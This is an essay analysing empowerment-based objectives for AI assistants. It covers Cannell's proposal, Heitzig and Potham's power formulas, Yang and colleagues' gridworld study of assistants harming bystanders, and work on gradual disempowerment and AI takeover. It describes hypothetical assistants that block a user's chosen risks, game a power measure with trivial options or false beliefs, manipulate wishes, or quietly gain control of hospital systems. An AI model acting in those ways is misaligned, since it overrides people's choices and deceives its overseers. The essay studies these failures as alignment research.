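The most common objection to protecting people's options is that people often have good reasons to give them up. Commenters raised it repeatedly in the online discussion of Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argued that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence, so an AI that increased these would help people whatever they valued, without needing a detailed model of their values.

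One commenter replied that such an AI would want her to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another pointed out that tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree give up freedom of movement for something they want more. The same commenter cited Du and colleagues' lunar lander, whose copilot kept it hovering when the empowerment bonus was too large.

Cannell answered that hovering looks good only over a short period. A pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would have the most options after landing safely. He also argued that people who seem to be giving up power are often converting it into another kind, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens friendships. He conceded that some choices, such as an expensive meal alone, trade future power for present pleasure. To account for these, he proposed that the AI learn what people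 want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

The commenter still objected that someone has to decide where the long term begins. An AI that looks only a short way ahead supervises people too closely, while one that looks too far ahead never lets them spend their savings. The objection is strong because much of a person's life consists of using her options. Maria may spend twenty years' savings on a year at sea, and no choice of time horizon would show whether that was a mistake.

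A constraint works better than maximisation here because it does not require the assistant to push her to save. But a rule against any decrease in her empowerment would still stop the assistant from booking the voyage. An exception for losses she chooses would fix this. Comparing the assistant's actions with doing nothing partly provides that exception, because if she would have booked the voyage anyway, the assistant's help causes no further loss.

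The exception has to be wide enough to prevent paternalism. An agent of the kind Heitzig and Potham describe would give a person the means to harm herself only if it thought she most probably would not. It might refuse to help Maria buy a motorcycle for the same reason it disables its destroy button. Defenders of such an agent can say it protects her future self, who will want to be alive and able to choose. Cannell made this argument about someone who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. Before the illness she would have wanted others to protect her, and she would probably accept a cure.

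That is a good argument for stepping in when an emergency has distorted someone's judgement, but a bad one for overriding Maria's plan, held since she was twenty, to ride a motorcycle. As Wall pointed out, people lead their lives partly by making commitments that limit their later choices. An assistant that blocked every such commitment would preserve Maria's options but take away her right to choose among them. In the same discussion, a commenter proposed that an AI should suggest ways for people to become more powerful but act only with their permission. This is close to OpenAI's rule that a model may warn a user about something she might regret but must let her decide.

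Permission counts for less if the assistant has shaped the wish behind it. A commenter compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power. She may be equally powerful from Tuesday on, and it is unclear how the formula would score the two cases differently. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the wealth itself. This is a reason to expect less brainwashing, but the formula still would not penalize it. A limit on how much power a person can lose therefore needs a separate rule against manipulation, such as Christman's test of whether she would object if she knew how she came to have the wish.

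### Wrong models and cheap compliance

An assistant has to estimate its effect on Maria's power in order to limit it, and the estimate may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham address this risk by having their agent maximise softly, so that it doesn't rely entirely on an action that only seems to empower people. A constrained assistant could leave a safety margin instead. Suppose the floor is 0.5 bits of unaided power, and the assistant estimates that Maria could reach each of her four goals alone with 60% probability, give or take 10 percentage points. At 60% she would have 0.53 bits, which is above the floor, but at 50% she would have 0 bits. A cautious rule would require the low estimate to meet the floor, so the assistant would have to give her more practice or find out more about what she can do.

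A margin doesn't help if the assistant can influence the measurement. A constrained assistant has less reason to fake extra bits than a maximiser does, because it gains nothing beyond the limit, but it still has a reason to satisfy the rule with as little effort as possible. It could close off a career that Maria cares about and make up the lost bits with goals she would never pursue, such as choosing among eight fonts. Setting a separate floor for each important goal would prevent this, though someone would have to choose the goals.

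An assistant could also comply easily by giving people false beliefs, which Heitzig and Potham warn can raise measured power. A strict constraint could even prevent it from correcting those beliefs. If an assistant had misled the nurses on Maria's ward into covering one another's shifts, telling them the truth might end the arrangement and reduce everyone's measured power. An assistant bound never to reduce that power would have to keep quiet, even if Maria asked. Honesty therefore needs to be a separate requirement that the assistant cannot trade for higher measured power.

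Finally, a constraint on Maria's losses does not limit what the assistant gains. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the system can understand and use. The assistant could gain control of the rotas, payroll and hiring at Maria's hospital without her power ever falling. Attainable utility preservation would penalise at least some of those gains, because it counts increases in the agent's own abilities. A developer worried about both problems could combine it with a limit on Maria's losses.

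## Effects on bystanders and whole populations

An assistant can respect every limit on what it does to its user and still harm other people. Suppose Maria's manager, Tomas, has a scheduling assistant, and the hospital has four meeting rooms of different sizes. Tomas and Maria each need at most one room on Friday. If the assistant books one room for Tomas, he can use it or not, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment. Maria can choose one of the other three or none, which gives her 2 bits. If the assistant books all four so that Tomas can choose one or none on the day, he has 2.32 bits and Maria has 0. An assistant that maximised his empowerment would book them all, and a constraint that protected only his power would not prevent this.

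### Losses to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give a similar example and define the loss to a bystander, meaning someone affected by an assistant that is working for another person:

bystander disempowerment = E(with a reference assistant) − E(with the trained assistant)

E is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with later steps counting for less. The trained assistant disempowers her if the result is above zero. An assistant that books all four rooms leaves Maria with up to 2 bits less empowerment than an assistant that books one.

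Effective empowerment concerns what Maria can bring about by her own actions. If Tomas's assistant booked every room but let her have one when it chose, she would still hold some meetings, so a measure of which states remain reachable might show no loss. But her effective empowerment over the rooms would be zero, because her requests would make no difference.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such losses occur. They call an action a tradeoff if, compared with the reference assistant's behaviour, it increases the user's long-run empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least a certain amount. If the trained assistant chooses tradeoffs more often than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses more from those extra choices than she gains from everything else the assistant does differently, she ends up disempowered. For example, ten extra tradeoffs that each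 reduce Maria's empowerment by 0.3 bits outweigh other gains of up to 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up losses it already assumes, and it does not predict when training will produce them. It does show that disempowering a bystander requires no hostile aim, only a developer who rewards the assistant for the user's gains and ignores the bystander's losses.

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal square, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach particular goals, and neither objective took account of the bystander. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. The table shows how often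 the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a clear difference only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. When the assistant that helped with goals could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly if she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise. They think the other assistant had no reason to freeze her because it calculated the user's empowerment as if she moved at random. If so, a simplification in the calculation protected her, and improving the calculation might remove that protection.

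More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box from anywhere harmed the bystander less often than one that had to stand beside the box. The researchers think the more capable assistant had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. One of the least capable assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal until the end.

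These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts kept only those in which boxes could trap the user. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects helped as often as they hurt would score about 50%. Most of the rates are near 50%, and only the 96% is far above it.

Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on what it is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left her there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes free her by accident, but it would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

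The simulated people in these tests follow the shortest path to their goals and never adapt to the assistant. Maria, by contrast, could complain to Tomas, which might end the problem in a day. She could also get her own assistant that books rooms even earlier. The two assistants might then reserve every room months ahead, leaving colleagues without assistants worse off than before.

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. She also reached her goals more often, but the user reached his less often. In the meeting-room example, the sum is 3 bits if the assistant books one room and 2.32 bits if it books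 all four, so an assistant trained this way would book one and leave Maria her choice.

### Combining power across people

An assistant that maximises the sum of people's individual power can still sacrifice one person for others. Suppose Maria and three managers each have 1 bit of power, and a new booking system would reduce Maria to 0 bits and raise each manager to 3. The sum would rise from 4 to 9, so the assistant would install the system.

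Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum. With ξ = 1, someone with 1 bit adds 0.5 and someone with 3 bits adds 0.125. A smaller sum means a higher total, so a given increase in power raises the total most when it goes to people who have the least.

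They derive this form from requirements like those for individual power. One is that everyone counts alike. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing. A third is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided that the first still has at least as much as the second. The same formula follows if the third is replaced by a requirement that some losses to one person be too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for.

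| | Maria | Each of three managers | Simple sum | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| New system | 0 bits | 3 bits | 9 | −0.46 | −0.07 |

With ξ = 1, the new system still looks better. With ξ = 2, it looks worse, and it would look worse even if the managers' power became unlimited. When Maria's last bit disappears, her share of the sum rises from 2^(−ξ) to 1. The most that k others with 1 bit each can take off the sum is k × 2^(−ξ), however powerful they become. Their gains therefore can't make up for her loss if

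k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

This protects her against one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2 and seven when ξ = 3.

Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. However, the formula protects Maria much less than a right would. Suppose she has 500 colleagues with 1 bit each. With ξ = 2, the formula would let an assistant take her last bit if each colleague gained just over 0.004 bits. A simple sum would require each to gain 0.002 bits, so in a group this large the formula is only about twice as protective. A developer could raise ξ, but would have to keep raising it as the group grew. A separate floor for each person would protect her more directly.

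Under the formula, a small benefit to one person can also outweigh large losses to others. With ξ = 2, it favours taking 1 bit from each of ten people who have 4 bits to raise one person from 0 to 0.1 bits. Each of the ten would lose half the goals they could reach, assuming they could reach each one with certainty, and the person they helped would hardly notice the gain.

Another objection is that the formula doesn't account for why someone has little power. A nun who chose to live in a convent, a prisoner who attacks people when he can and a patient who can't leave her bed have the same claim on help if their scores are the same. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because the victims would lose power. That would limit how much it helps the prisoner, but it might keep offering the nun ways to leave. Whoever writes the list of goals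 also influences who counts as least powerful.

These objections are more serious if an assistant maximises P than if P only limits what it may do. An assistant that maximised P could spend its day looking for the least powerful person in the building, which would be of little use to Tomas. If Heitzig and Potham's long-term limit applied to everyone's combined power, his assistant could book the room he needs and leave the other three free.

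### Institutions that no longer need people

Much of what matters to Maria, such as whether her town has a hospital, depends on institutions that no single person controls. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over these institutions through a series of ordinary improvements in AI. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
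2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI can help them do it more effectively.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. For example, companies can use their wealth to change laws, and the new laws can make them richer.
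6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer influence what happens, and may eventually be unable to obtain what they need to live.

A hospital that needs nurses has to offer conditions they will accept and negotiate if they strike. If machines did the nursing, the hospital could ignore a strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour to a rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil. Because such a state doesn't depend on taxing its people's work, it has less reason to listen to them.

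The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. So people can keep their influence after an institution stops needing their work. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and pensioners live among people who do. Neither case shows what would happen if a state needed almost no one's work or taxes.

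The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and people as passive. In his view, they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and they leave out organised resistance and conflict. He points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, nurses who expect machines to replace them could strike, form alliances or elect a government that restricts the machines before the hospital buys any.

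Jedlička thinks the fear of advanced AI might cause severe social disruption before the technology arrives. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but the danger remains because resistance also depends on leverage. A nurses' strike, for example, works while the hospital still needs nurses. His objection is strong if people respond early, but if each step seems too small to fight over, they may not organise until their labour no longer matters.

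### AI gaining power and people losing it

AI systems can become more powerful without people becoming less so. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more as a result, and the patients who recover can do more too. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If someone holds it illegitimately, the people under it are disempowered by definition. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, so anyone who concludes from it that people would be disempowered needs a further argument.

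Bales also distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- *Disenfranchisement*: people lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

People can lose influence over civilisation as a whole while keeping control of their own lives. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. People still run their own planet but have no say in most of what civilisation does. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar economic possibility, relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy while their influence shrinks. Whether this is bad depends partly on values, and Bales leaves the question open.

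Bales mainly considers AI systems that seize power. He argues that they would have most reason to dominate people if they were strong enough to overpower us but still needed our labour or feared our resistance. Weaker systems could not dominate us, and much stronger ones might have nothing to gain from it. He also notes that trade might serve such systems better than force. The most extreme outcomes depend on further assumptions, such as AI systems having goals with no limit in time or scale, and he considers the arguments for these assumptions speculative.

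Gradual disempowerment requires fewer of these assumptions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking it. When AI systems no longer need human labour, they have less reason to dominate people, but institutions also have less reason to look after people. People could therefore avoid being dominated and still lose their influence over institutions.

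### More power for each person, less for everyone together

Measures of individual power can miss this kind of loss. Suppose 10,001 residents of Maria's town vote on whether to keep the hospital open, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Maria's vote decides the result only if the others tie, which has a probability of about 0.8%, so she gets the result she votes for 50.4% of the time. If the council then hands the decision to software that nobody in the town can influence or predict, her chance falls only to 50%.

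Under the formula for individual power with ζ = 2, losing the vote reduces Maria's power by only 0.02 bits. If a new assistant gives her 1 more bit of power over her private life, and the two matters don't affect each other, her individual power rises by 0.98 bits. The same is true of every other resident, so the simple sum and Heitzig and Potham's P both rise. Yet the residents can no longer decide by voting together whether the hospital stays open.

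The result is even stranger if the software always closes the hospital. Each resident's power over the matter rises from −0.98 bits to 0, because the formula scores one certain outcome higher than two uncertain ones. By this measure, abolishing the vote would empower everyone, even without the assistants.

Heitzig and Potham briefly suggest measuring collective power by calculating how likely a group is to reach its goals if its members pursue them together. The residents as a group could secure either result by voting, which gives them 1 bit. Once the software decides, they have −1 bit if its decision is unpredictable and 0 if it always closes the hospital. The measure reflects this loss, but it would need several additions to work outside such a simple example.

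A measure of a group's collective power would need a realistic account of how people organise. Ten thousand residents who could agree instantly would be very powerful, but real residents have to find one another, argue and trust that others will turn up. If a company's AI assistants handled most of their conversations and made organising harder, the residents could lose collective power while keeping the vote. Someone would also have to choose which groups to measure, since even 20 people can form more than a million groups.

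The measure would have to show whom a group's power affects. A majority that can close the only clinic in a poor district has more collective power than one that can't, but the district's residents have less control over their lives. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's ability to influence one another's power.

An evaluation should also test whether people would keep their influence if institutions stopped needing them, much as measuring unaided power tests what a person can do without an AI assistant. A council might follow every vote today because it depends on residents' taxes, then ignore their votes once automated businesses provide all its revenue. Until then, its record would look the same whether or not residents could enforce the results, so researchers would have to examine who can enforce them.

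Finally, like individual power, the measure would not show whether people's wishes were their own. If assistants persuaded a town's residents to close the hospital, the town would score as highly as one whose residents had made up their own minds.
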